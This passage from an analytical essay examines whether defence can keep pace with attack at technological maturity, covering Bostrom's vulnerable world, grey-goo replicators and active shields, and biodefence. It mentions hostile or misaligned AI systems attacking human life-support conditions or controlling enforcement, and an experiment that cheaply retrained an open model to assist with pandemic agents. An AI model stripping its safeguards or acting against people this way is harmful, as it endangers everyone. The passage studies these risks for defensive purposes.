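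A recipe for ruin might also look absurd until someone understood the science. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts ordinary fires out. Burning magnesium, though, is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the deserts alight. But as Nielsen says, whether such recipes exist depends on a civilisation's surroundings as well as on the laws of physics, and a mature civilisation could change its surroundings. The inhabitants of the magnesium planet, for example, could clear firebreaks if they understood the danger in time.

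Nielsen's real-world example is ordinary fire. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, while in the United States in 2014 fire protection cost an estimated $273 billion and fire losses came to $55 billion. These figures show that people can live with a cheap means of destruction when each use does limited harm, but Nielsen is worried about something a few orders of magnitude worse. The figures do not measure an offence-defence balance, because most fires are accidents and nobody knows what the losses would have been without the spending.

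### Do general principles favour the attacker?

A house takes months to build, but a bomb can flatten it in a second. There are far more ways to arrange bricks as rubble than as a house, so almost any large disturbance damages the house. This is also true of bodies and cities, and technological maturity will not change it. But the offence-defence balance depends on how hard it is to destroy something compared with protecting it, not with building it. One form of protection is to keep spare copies. For example, people could build 100 refuges, and survivors in any one of them could rebuild. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of destroying each refuge, the probability that it destroys all of them is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000.

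The refuges must not share a weakness. A disease that spread between them, or a flaw in software they all used, could raise the chance of losing everything to nearly 90%. Destruction has a lasting advantage only if the damage reaches every copy before the survivors can replace what they have lost, and nothing about ordered structures in general guarantees that it will.

Attackers also choose when and where to strike. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, this advantage disappeared once the defender could cover every point, so the argument holds only if full coverage is impossible or unaffordable. It also requires local damage to have global consequences, because a surprise attack on one of a thousand separate settlements leaves 999 that now know about the weapon. Defenders can also hide, although they may not know when hiding has failed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US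 Pacific Fleet who said that, for part of the Cold War, American forces could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where they were.

The common argument that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once is true of a single barrier around something irreplaceable. With five independent barriers that each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in 100,000 gets through, and if people can repair the damage, the attacker has to succeed repeatedly before they finish the repairs. But any constant yearly chance of irreversible failure adds up over centuries, so for a civilisation that hopes to last, this argument is the strongest of the three. It holds only if one success does irreversible harm and attempts do not become steadily rarer.

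Redundancy, repair and dispersal therefore weaken all three arguments, but they help least against weapons that spread by themselves or destroy everything at once. Self-copying machines and engineered pathogens might spread faster than people could contain them, and some physicists have considered whether a change in the vacuum could destroy everything in its path. Whether defence could succeed depends on the details of each weapon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to weaponise than to defend against. They are concerned with the coming years, so their argument leaves open what the best possible biological defences could do.

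### Prevention in place of blocking

If nobody can block a weapon, people have to prevent its use. Bostrom considers four ways to do this: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing and global governance.

He rejects a general halt to invention because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Selective restraint can help, and so can developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. But developing them in the right order only delays the danger if destruction still has the advantage at technological maturity. Sandberg reviewed past bans and writes that "none of the bans have been watertight." Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can make the technology cheaply in small, hidden places.

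Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from weapons that individuals can use. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would use such weapons to devastate civilisation, would cut this risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them a given weapon would require. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, and the number needed could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting their number to 5,000 removes the danger only if the weapon needs more than 5,000 users, which has a probability of about 7.5%. If the weapon needs only one user, removing the danger means reducing their number to zero.

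That leaves preventive policing for individuals and global governance for states. A world authority could order all states to dismantle the weapon and send inspectors to check, or keep its own arsenal in case any state cheated. Some dangers require both, because a disease from one country that refused to monitor its citizens could kill billions elsewhere. Bostrom thinks the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, so research could safely continue.

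Like blocking, policing would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose 8,000 people want to destroy civilisation, one success is enough, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding in any year if nobody interferes. Civilisation's chance of surviving a single year is then about 0.03%. If the police stopped 99.9% of the attempts that would have succeeded, the chance of catastrophe would still be 55% each century. To reduce that chance to 1%, the police could miss only about one in 80,000 of those attempts.

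### What the lack of evidence implies

Nobody has a sample of mature technologies to examine, and critics doubt that the trend so far supports the hypothesis. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely but extreme cases leads to bad policy, just as lawyers say bad cases make bad law.

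Bostrom leaves the question open, and the record of harmless inventions is weak evidence about the distant future. Suppose people have drawn 10,000 balls from his urn of inventions, none of them black. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every proportion of black balls as equally likely, gives a chance of about one in 10,000 that the next ball is black, and an even chance that at least one of the next 10,000 is. However, the rule treats all inventions as alike, and later ones may be more powerful. Its starting assumption is also no better founded than a more optimistic one.

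A different argument for optimism is that any easy route to ruin would already have occurred by chance in nature. Nielsen replies that natural processes try possibilities at random. Billions of years are enough to try only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange water molecules, for example, whereas someone who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous ones. He defines the "Friendly World Hypothesis" as the view that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make ruin nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or governance, which is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. Nielsen suspects that the world is vulnerable. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who thinks this extremely unlikely, and says neither could prove his case.

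### Tyranny as the price of safety

The surveillance that prevents a catastrophe could also protect a despot from every rebellion, and so lock in a tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges this danger but offers several replies. The policing he has in mind needs only to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes. A system could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used it, and could show officials only the information they needed. Society might also build the system and leave it mostly switched off, though he admits this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Waiting until a threat appears may not work, because a dangerous discovery could leave only hours or days to respond, while a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. Building one carefully before a crisis might also keep society from building a worse one in a panic.

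These replies are stronger for some versions of the hypothesis than for others. Humanity could recover from a terrible disaster that killed 15% of people, but not from a permanent global tyranny. Someone whose main concern is existential risk could therefore reasonably refuse the bargain unless the weapon threatened extinction or permanent collapse. Bostrom leaves the overall judgement open. The bargain gets worse if AI systems that might be misaligned do the enforcing.

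### Fragility without an attacker

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball. Harmless technologies come to depend on one another, and the whole becomes easier to break than its parts. If a system needs all of its *N* components, and component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the probability that the system fails is

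1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ), with *n* = *N*.

A system that needs all of its 100 components fails 63% of the time if each has an independent 1% chance of failing. Manheim compares an old family farm, which needed a blacksmith and draft animals and could borrow from its neighbours, with a modern one that relies on satellites, chip factories and remote servers. Many modern farms rely on the same satellites, factories and servers, so those farms could all fail together.

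Manheim proposes that, if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock that causes complete collapse is almost certain. He says the proposal fails if any of its three assumptions is false: that at least one critical system, such as agriculture, keeps trading resilience for efficiency; that society does not become so rich that spare capacity costs it almost nothing; and that some weaknesses remain hard to find. He does not accept computer networks as a counterexample, although they keep working when individual machines fail, because engineers designed them to survive the faults they expected and had reason to economise on protection against anything else.

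All three assumptions seem less likely to hold at technological maturity, when a civilisation would be very productive and would understand its machines well. But it could understand every component and still fail to foresee some of their interactions, and competition could use up the spare resources. If Manheim is right, preventive policing would not help much, because there would be no plotter to catch. A single global system of control might even add to the danger, because everyone would come to depend on it too.

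### Dangerous knowledge and obedient AI

Nielsen's 2025 essay applies the worry about dangerous technology to superintelligent AI. He objects to treating alignment as the main goal of AI safety, arguing that deep understanding of the world is useful for both good and harm. For example, quantum mechanics helped produce modern electronics and medicine, but also nuclear weapons. AI systems that greatly speed up science would find dangerous truths along with useful ones and let people act on them with much less expertise.

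The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why expertise matters. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian cited by Nielsen, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears AI could supply the competence such groups have usually lacked.

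An aligned AI could refuse to help attackers, but armies, open-source developers or criminals could still build others without the same limits. Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build, because "understand reality" is a clear goal while people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues made a freely available model far more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents by retraining it for only a few hundred dollars. He also thinks alignment research may bring the danger closer, because it makes AI products more attractive and so draws in money. He would put more effort into governance and defences outside the AI companies.

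The argument depends on a recipe for ruin existing, which Nielsen thinks likely but cannot show. It applies even if AI systems stay under control. At technological maturity, faster discovery would no longer matter, because people would already have the knowledge. Bostrom's question of whether anyone could block the weapon or prevent its use would remain.

Steven Byrnes objected that alignment really is the goal if a single superintelligent AI ends up in charge, because everything then depends on that system's objectives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to *ASI existential risk*, argued similarly that imperfect defences only buy time, whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide a stable long-term solution. Nielsen answers that alignment is necessary but secondary, and that companies will pay for it anyway. Even on his critics' account, an aligned system makes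 the world safe only if it can also stop everyone else from using the dangerous knowledge. To do that, it needs either a defence that works or the powers of policing and governance that Bostrom describes.

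## Hostile self-replicating machines

Self-replicating machines are hard to defend against because an attacker needs to build only one, and the living world supplies the material and energy for the rest. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described molecular nanotechnology, in which programmable machines of molecular size, named assemblers, could build almost anything atom by atom, including more assemblers. He warned that artificial "bacteria" able to digest almost anything could spread on the wind like pollen, multiply fast and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People came to call this scenario "grey goo".

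### Active shields

Drexler's proposed defence was the active shield, which would work rather like human white blood cells. Microscopic machines would patrol the environment, recognise dangerous replicators of any kind, and disable or dismantle them. He called it "active" to distinguish it from a fixed wall.

A shield would have to cope with whatever an intelligent enemy could design, which is much harder than coping with nature or careless users. Drexler therefore suggested that researchers develop shields by running both sides of an arms race on a laboratory scale, and look for the smallest defence that reliably wins. They would have to finish before anyone released a replicator, because a population that doubles every few minutes leaves no time to invent a countermeasure, build enough of it and spread it around the world.

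### Whether anyone could build them

Nobody has built an assembler, and chemists have disputed whether anyone could. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that an assembler would need to control every atom around a chemical reaction, and that its "fingers", also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler answered in a published exchange in 2003 that his designs had no such fingers and would instead bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make.

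In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) claims that Smalley refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. He also welcomes a 2006 review by the US National Research Council, which examined his technical work and called for experiments. But the passage he quotes is lukewarm. According to the review, the error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence".

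Progress since then in what people loosely call nanotechnology does not settle whether such machines are possible. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and microscopes that image single atoms all count as nanotechnology, yet none of them allows programmable manufacturing of large objects. Bacteria prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, the fastest in 15 to 20 minutes, but bacteria can digest only certain kinds of matter and need the right temperature and acidity. It remains a conjecture that physics allows a replicator that can consume nearly everything, so the calculations that follow describe machines that may be impossible.

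### Freitas's limits

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas made the first systematic attempt to work out how fast such machines could spread, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" here means the consumption of the environment. The computer scientist Hal Finney had several objections to the paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been conducted in generalities.

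Freitas estimates that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed them down, its descendants could consume the biosphere in about 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. He then considers what would slow them down.

Distance is a weak obstacle to self-replicating machines. Replicators that drift on the wind at 10 metres per second would take several weeks to spread around the globe from one place. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut that to 40 minutes. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* also notes that an attacker could distribute replicators through the biomass in advance, so how fast they spread from one place would no longer matter.

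Materials could matter more, because living things contain plenty of carbon but little sulphur, and some published designs for nanomachines use a lot of sulphur. Freitas calculates that waiting for enough sulphur could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, although better designs might need less. The machines would get most of their energy from biomass. Plants and other living matter on land hold about 100 million joules per square metre, ten times what sunlight delivers in a working day. Ordinary rock contains far too little energy to be a useful fuel.

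His most important limit is waste heat. Drexler had already noted in *Engines of Creation* that a sheet of assemblers building a metre-thick layer in a day would release enough heat per square metre to cook hundreds of steaks. Freitas applies this to the whole planet. Building one kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules (100 MJ) with the kinds of design he considers likely. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it gets hotter. If the last doubling of the population releases energy *E*, and the attacker wants to keep the average surface temperature at or below *T*, the doubling must take at least

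*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *S*),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, *σ* is a physical constant and *S* is the power arriving from the Sun. The first term in the brackets is the heat the planet radiates at temperature *T*, so the difference is the heat the replicators may add.

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
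|---|---|---|
| 4 °C above normal | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C above normal | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Boiling point of water | 12 days | 17 minutes |

An attacker therefore has to choose between speed and secrecy. Fast replicators heat the planet, which makes them easy to detect, and very fast ones would boil or burn the material they feed on. Freitas concludes that an attack slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, which he considers close to the threshold for immediate detection, would take about 20 months and leave plenty of time to respond.

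The 20 months in his table is the length of the last doubling alone. He writes elsewhere that the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as its last doubling, so the attack would take more than three years. But he also counts 100 MJ in the table for every kilogram of living matter, though only about 23% of it is carbon that could become replicators. Counting only the machines built would shorten the last doubling to about two months. Under his assumptions, a slow attack would therefore take between a few months and a few years.

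The right-hand column of the table matters more for a mature civilisation. Drexler has argued that chemical assembly could in theory release as little as 0.1 MJ of heat per kilogram if nearly every step were reversible. Freitas replies that nobody has a design that efficient, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living tissue would probably waste more. His objection is reasonable for early nanotechnology, but at technological maturity attackers would have nearly the most efficient designs possible. If 0.1 MJ per kilogram is achievable, an attack that warmed the Earth by 4 °C could finish its last doubling overnight.

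### What to watch for

Freitas recommends monitoring the whole planet continuously with infrared satellites to find unexplained hotspots, and directly sampling land, sea and air for replicators too sparse to show up as heat. He also calls for long-term research on defences and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that can forage for themselves, though computer simulations could continue.

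Direct sampling is essential because some replicators might multiply out of sight. Freitas considers machines that feed on methane under the seabed and then come ashore, and machines made of silicon and aluminium that grow on bare rock. He calculates that the seabed replicators would warm the water detectably once they totalled about 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the mass of the carbon available to them. Limited sunlight would slow the growth of those on rock, so they would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things.

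Airborne replicators would leave much less time. They would take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight, and Freitas calculates that they could block out the Sun two days after a single machine was released. Existing instruments could detect a 1% dimming of sunlight, but complete darkness would follow only about three and a half hours later. Dust monitors might give much earlier warning if they could tell replicators from ordinary dust.

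He also proposes a defence in which a million sites around the world would each launch 88 kilograms of machines. The machines would spread a net with holes less than half a thousandth of a millimetre wide and sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. They would weigh 88,000 tonnes in total and the replicators about 370 million tonnes, so by this calculation each tonne of defending machines would remove more than 4,000 tonnes of replicators. But nobody has tested such a net, and it would need a way to let birds and insects through while removing the replicators inside them.

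Freitas gives several reasons why defenders should have the advantage while replicators are still multiplying. Defenders can build and position their machines beforehand. The replicators have to hide, feed and copy themselves, while the defending machines only have to fight. Breaking a complicated machine also takes fewer resources than building one. This is a familiar argument for the attacker's advantage, but here it favours the defenders, because an attack by replicators depends on building enormous numbers of them.

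### The race

A simple illustration shows what decides the outcome. Suppose a replicator weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, and that the biosphere contains 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of carbon. This is roughly half the figure Freitas used, which changes the answer by only one doubling. The number of doublings needed to turn all that carbon into replicators is

log₂(5.5 × 10¹⁴ / 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 99.

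At 1,000 seconds per doubling, this takes about 27 hours if heat and transport are ignored. If the defenders first notice the replicators when they weigh one tonne in total, 60 doublings have already happened and 39 remain, which leaves about 11 hours.

The defenders need to act well before the end of those 11 hours. According to Freitas, defenders that do not replicate can stop the enemy population from growing if their total mass is at least *f*/*c* times that of the replicators, where *f* is the time a defender takes to find and destroy a replicator and *c* is the time a replicator takes to copy itself. This ratio measures the offence-defence balance in terms of mass. If *f* is 10 seconds and *c* is 1,000 seconds, one tonne of defenders can hold back 100 tonnes of replicators. If *f* is 10,000 seconds instead, the defenders need ten times the replicators' mass.

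Combining this rule with exponential growth gives a deadline. If the replicators weigh *m* when someone notices them, and the defenders have machines weighing *D* ready for use, the defenders must be in action within

*c* × log₂(*Dc* / *fm*).

As a starting point, suppose that copying a replicator and destroying one each take 1,000 seconds. Suppose also that the defenders detect the replicators when their total mass reaches one tonne, and that they have 100,000 tonnes of machines, slightly more than the mass of Freitas's atmospheric net.

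| Situation | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.6 hours |
| Detection at 1 kilogram | 7.4 hours |
| 100 million tonnes of defenders | 7.4 hours |
| Copying takes 10,000 seconds | 55 hours |
| Copying takes 100 seconds | 22 minutes |

Making sensors a thousand times more sensitive gains less than three extra hours, and so does building a thousand times as many defenders. Slowing the replicators by a factor of ten adds more than two days. The speed of copying matters more because it multiplies the whole expression, while the other quantities appear only inside a logarithm. Heat, scarce materials and interference from defenders all slow copying, so they could improve security more than a huge arsenal would. Defenders still have to be stationed near where they will be needed, because a machine that spends five hours travelling arrives too late.

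The illustration also shows why replicators weaken one of the more hopeful arguments about mature civilisations, that peaceful people will control far more resources than attackers. An attacker who starts with a trillionth of a gram of replicators and is left undisturbed for the first day can match almost anyone's resources.

However, if defenders copied themselves as fast as attackers, they could keep any lead they started with and would face no fixed deadline. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought defenders would need to replicate, for a similar reason. He suspected that researchers had moved away from self-replication largely for political reasons. Freitas prefers defenders that cannot replicate, which are safer but make early detection and stockpiling much more important.

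Including heat in the illustration helps the defenders greatly, but only against an attack on the whole biosphere. At 100 MJ per kilogram, replicators that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds would reach the 4 °C limit at a total mass of about 100 million tonnes, roughly a day after the first machine. From then on they could add only about 100,000 tonnes per second, and would need another two months to use up the carbon. Because growth would no longer be exponential, late defenders could still catch up.

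### Attacks that stay small

An attacker who wants to kill people does not need replicators that consume the biosphere. Freitas considers replicators that multiply quietly and then switch from copying themselves to destruction. He points out that the defenders then lose most of their advantages and keep only the benefit of having prepared.

His example is a swarm of microscopic machines that drill through a human body. By his formula, about 40 grams of them would kill a person in one second, but one milligram would need about 60 years. Halving the mass quadruples the time, so about a seventh of a gram would take a day. Killing eight billion people in a day would therefore require about 1,100 tonnes. Under the assumptions of the race above, replicators could reach this total in about 19 hours, and someone who noticed them at one tonne would have less than three hours left. They would release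 far too little heat to warm the planet noticeably. This extrapolation ignores how the machines would get into everyone's body, but it shows that satellites looking for heat would miss the most dangerous kind of attack.

Freitas's remedy is much closer surveillance. About 10²¹ microscopic monitors, with a total volume of 1,000 cubic metres, could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. He estimates that they would use 10 gigawatts, about 0.1% of the power people used in 2000. More monitors inside each person could check every cell daily. This is surprisingly little machinery, but the monitors would have to recognise an enemy designed to look harmless. Defenders would face much the same problem with engineered diseases, which are living replicators.

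### Accidents and lone attackers

Much of the public fear of grey goo concerns an accident in which useful replicators escape and multiply uncontrollably. Freitas thought this highly unlikely, because a machine able to live off the natural environment would need long and deliberate design. Drexler had described his assemblers as dependent on specially prepared materials, and by 1992 he had decided that tiny self-replicating machines were unnecessary, since a desktop factory with fixed machinery would be simpler and more efficient.

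Chris Phoenix and Drexler developed this argument in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). A factory could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but none of the machines could move about, feed on natural materials or evolve. Cutting off the supply of prepared chemicals or instructions would stop production. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article about the paper, Drexler complained that the fear of runaway machines had diverted attention from serious issues, including competition between states.

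Safer factories greatly reduce the risk of an accident because they remove any ordinary reason to build a free-living replicator, but they do much less to stop someone who wants to build one. Phoenix and Drexler accept that people could build such a machine deliberately, though they think it would be difficult and that few would have a reason to try, and they recommend a ban. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* also argues that safeguards against accidental replicators do not remove the threat of grey goo.

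The obvious defence against a lone attacker is to limit what factories will make. *Unbounding the Future*, a book on the Foresight Institute's website, describes factories that produce only approved goods and cannot copy themselves. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) propose a centrally controlled version for wide use, which they say would pose no inherent danger. If the controls hold, people can have cheap manufacturing without gaining the means to make weapons.

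Restricting factories is a form of prevention, so it has the weaknesses of preventive policing. Someone has to keep unrestricted factories out of circulation, and one leak might be enough to defeat the controls if factories could copy themselves. Technological maturity makes this harder because the knowledge needed to build an unrestricted factory already exists, but it also lets the authorities have sensors and shields ready in case the controls fail. A lone attacker would then have to get past the sensors and shields, starting from only a small seed. Shields look most promising against such an attacker, provided they can detect replicators at a few kilograms and respond within hours.

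### Shields that attack what they protect

The computer scientist Bill Joy made the best-known objection to active shields in a *Wired* article in April 2000. He argued that a shield would be extremely dangerous because nothing could prevent it from developing something like an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere. He proposed instead that people "relinquish" the most dangerous technologies, meaning stop developing them. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) recounts that the article introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers, and that one of them called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

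The harm from a shield's mistakes would depend on how they are distributed. Freitas's monitors would inspect about 10¹⁹ cells per second. If they wrongly destroyed one healthy cell in every billion, they would kill 10 billion cells per second, but over a year that would amount to only a billionth of all plant and animal cells. Scattered mistakes like these would hardly matter, but a shared flaw that made every monitor attack wheat could be catastrophic, and an attacker might try to create one.

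Defenders that cannot replicate, which Freitas prefers, limit the damage from a fault because a faulty stock of machines could never grow beyond its original size. Engineers could also use several independent designs and require them to agree before destroying anything. But fixed stocks run out, and waiting for agreement takes time that defenders may not have. In a 2004 piece for Nanotechnology Now, the novelist John Marlow wrote that an effective response to an outbreak would have to be immediate, but that handing the decision to a computer for speed would expose people to error or malice. Joy's worry would be even more serious if a misaligned AI controlled the shield.

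Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reply to Joy in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that giving up the research would make the world more dangerous. They expect a ban to fail and think it would mainly hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. This is a strong argument against relinquishment if they are right about bans, but a shield could be necessary and still be dangerous.

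### Rival powers

States are a different problem because they can build weapons openly and may have as many resources as the defender. The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that molecular manufacturing could make relations between armed states dangerously unstable. Factories that build more factories could produce weapons at an exponentially growing rate, so a state that started slightly earlier than its rival could gain an overwhelming lead in arms. A state that feared falling behind would have reason to strike before its rival's production took off.

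Drexler expects a 10-kilogram factory to make its own weight in products within hours. Even if military production doubled only once a day, a country that began a week before its rival would be producing 128 times as much, and one that began two weeks before would be producing more than 16,000 times as much. Each government would have only days to find out what the other was doing and decide whether to attack. There would then be a race between the factories that make replicators and defenders, as well as between the replicators and defenders themselves.

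Active shields might make this situation more or less stable. A shield that reliably stopped replicators would reduce what an enemy could gain by attacking first. But a state with a good shield could also release replicators with less fear of harming itself, and its rival might decide to strike before the shield was finished. Inspectors also could not easily tell defensive machines from weapons, because both would be tiny machines built to find targets and take them apart.

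Gubrud's own answer was political. He thought states would have to give up military confrontation and accept a common system of security. Phoenix and Drexler likewise treat dangerous nanotechnology mainly as a problem of military competition and arms control. Deterrence might also help, but only if each side could hide enough factories and weapons from mature sensors to retaliate after a first strike.

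The production race should also weaken at technological maturity. Exponential growth cannot continue once states have claimed the available matter and energy, and a week's head start gives little advantage when every power's factories are already at full capacity. Gubrud's argument is therefore strongest for the years when molecular manufacturing is new. But if each side could still destroy the other's arsenal before it was used, both would have a reason to strike first even after production levelled off. In a war between them, a shield designed to stop a few kilograms of replicators from a lone attacker would face millions of tonnes released everywhere at once.

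## Protecting human bodies and the biosphere

A human body works only in a narrow range of conditions. It needs air with enough oxygen and very little poison, clean water, food from other organisms, and an internal temperature within a few degrees of 37 °C. Machines need power, cooling and spare parts, so machines trying to kill people could attack conditions that they don't need themselves.

### What people need and machines do not

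Christiano gives this human fragility as one reason people might fare worse than hostile AI systems even with equal resources, but he points out that machines also depend on vulnerable infrastructure. Today's AI systems run on chips from a handful of factories, and people run the mines, power stations and repair crews behind them, so an AI system that wrecked the human economy now would probably destroy itself too. Technological maturity would remove much of this protection, because compact factories that can build more factories could replace the long supply chains.

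*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* gives the example of poisoning the atmosphere, which would exploit human fragility directly. According to the essay, people would need enormously expensive controlled environments, and the vast majority would probably die anyway. The atmosphere weighs about 5 million billion tonnes, so an attacker using a poison that kills at one part per million would need about 5 billion tonnes of it, more than all the cement the world makes in a year. Only an attacker with planetary-scale industry, or with replicators, could produce that much.

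Supplying survivors with breathable air would take little energy. A person uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, and making that much by splitting water takes about 5 kilowatt-hours. Doing this for eight billion people would require 1.7 million megawatts, less than a tenth of the power humanity uses now, and filtering the poison out of the air might take much less. It would be harder to have sealed rooms ready for everyone before the attack begins.

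To deter such an attacker, people would have to threaten its power stations and factories, because it would not be deterred by a threat to ruin the air in return. One reader of the essay objected that we can learn little from human wars, since the victor nearly always wants somewhere habitable to live afterwards. The reader thought people's treatment of rainforests, buffalo and rats might be a better guide.

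### Why biology favours attack today

Disease needs far less material than a poison to harm people, because the pathogen multiplies inside its victims. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang judged in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that biology currently favours the attacker. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that attackers have this advantage because a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that several companies released AI models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

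Suppose 1,000 people have a new disease and the number doubles every three days. If nothing slowed the spread, the disease would reach everyone on Earth in about 70 days. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Even if an AI system could design a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to make and administer billions of doses. An attacker could also release several diseases at once.

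These judgements are about defences that begin after an attack and use the tools of the 2020s. Amodei allows that future technology might shift the balance towards defence. A mature civilisation could already be running defences that work against any pathogen.

### Barriers that work against any germ

A vaccine trains the body to recognise a particular germ, so somebody has to identify the germ first. A filter traps particles by their size and motion, and ultraviolet light damages the genetic material that all viruses and bacteria carry. People can therefore install filters and ultraviolet lamps years before an attack, without knowing what the attacker will make.

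Carl Shulman's *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020) bases its case for lasting safety on barriers of this kind and on cheap genetic sequencing. Sequencing machines can read all the genetic material in a sample, including that of organisms nobody has seen before. Shulman imagines using them to check sewage, hospitals and airports, and eventually water dripping from air conditioners in ordinary buildings. They would reveal a new organism as it spread, even if nobody felt ill yet, and people could then test everyone and isolate those infected. In the Italian town of Vò, universal testing in 2020 found that 3% of residents had the coronavirus. Ten days later the figure was 0.3%, and then it fell to zero.

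As in Buterin's example, defences can end an epidemic without stopping every infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, the defences need to block more than

1 − 1/*R*

of transmission. That is two-thirds when *R* is 3, and 93% when *R* is 15.

Laboratory results suggest that light alone could remove most germs from the air of a room. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, sprayed bacteria into a ventilated chamber and switched on five lamps that emit a short-wavelength ultraviolet light. They kept the dose to skin within occupational limits. If ventilation replaces the air *v* times an hour and the lamps do the work of another *u* replacements, the share of airborne germs that remains is

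*v* / (*v* + *u*).

The chamber had 3 air changes an hour and the lamps added the equivalent of 184, so only 1.6% of the bacteria remained.

Results in real buildings are much weaker. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults* (Shoubridge et al., 2025) reports a trial of germicidal lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The trial found no statistically clear fall in respiratory infections on its main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested a fall of about 12%. Lamps in a lounge can't protect a resident who is infected in a bedroom, so incomplete coverage may give little protection. The trial is therefore better evidence about partial use of lamps than about a building designed to stop infection everywhere.

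Shulman's model for complete coverage is the highest level of laboratory containment (BSL-4), where workers wear positive-pressure suits and the building filters and sterilises whatever leaves it. He reports a rate of about one accident per several hundred worker-years. A country of 60 million people living at that standard, with one breach per 300 person-years, would have 200,000 breaches a year. Testing and isolation would therefore have to back up the barriers, though Shulman expects research could greatly reduce the accident rate.

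Such buildings cost roughly $700 to $1,200 per square foot, while the median home in San Francisco cost nearly $1,000 per square foot when he wrote. He guesses that some rich countries could protect themselves this way with today's technology if they had years of warning, but that it would take most of their economic output. He doesn't expect them to spend that much on a speculative danger, but he expects that to change if AI and robotics make the world many times richer, or if the threat becomes obvious enough to frighten people into building.

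Barriers also reveal little to an attacker, whereas research into every possible disease produces a list that includes some nobody can cure. But Shulman notes that barriers could also increase the danger, because better protective equipment makes accidents less likely, and fear of accidents helps discourage people from making biological weapons.

If Shulman is right, disease would add almost nothing to a mature civilisation's residual risk, and biology would be dangerous for a limited period, perhaps a few decades. The physical principles behind this are sound, but the conclusion also depends on falling prices and on people maintaining the equipment through long periods when nothing happens.

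### Mirror bacteria

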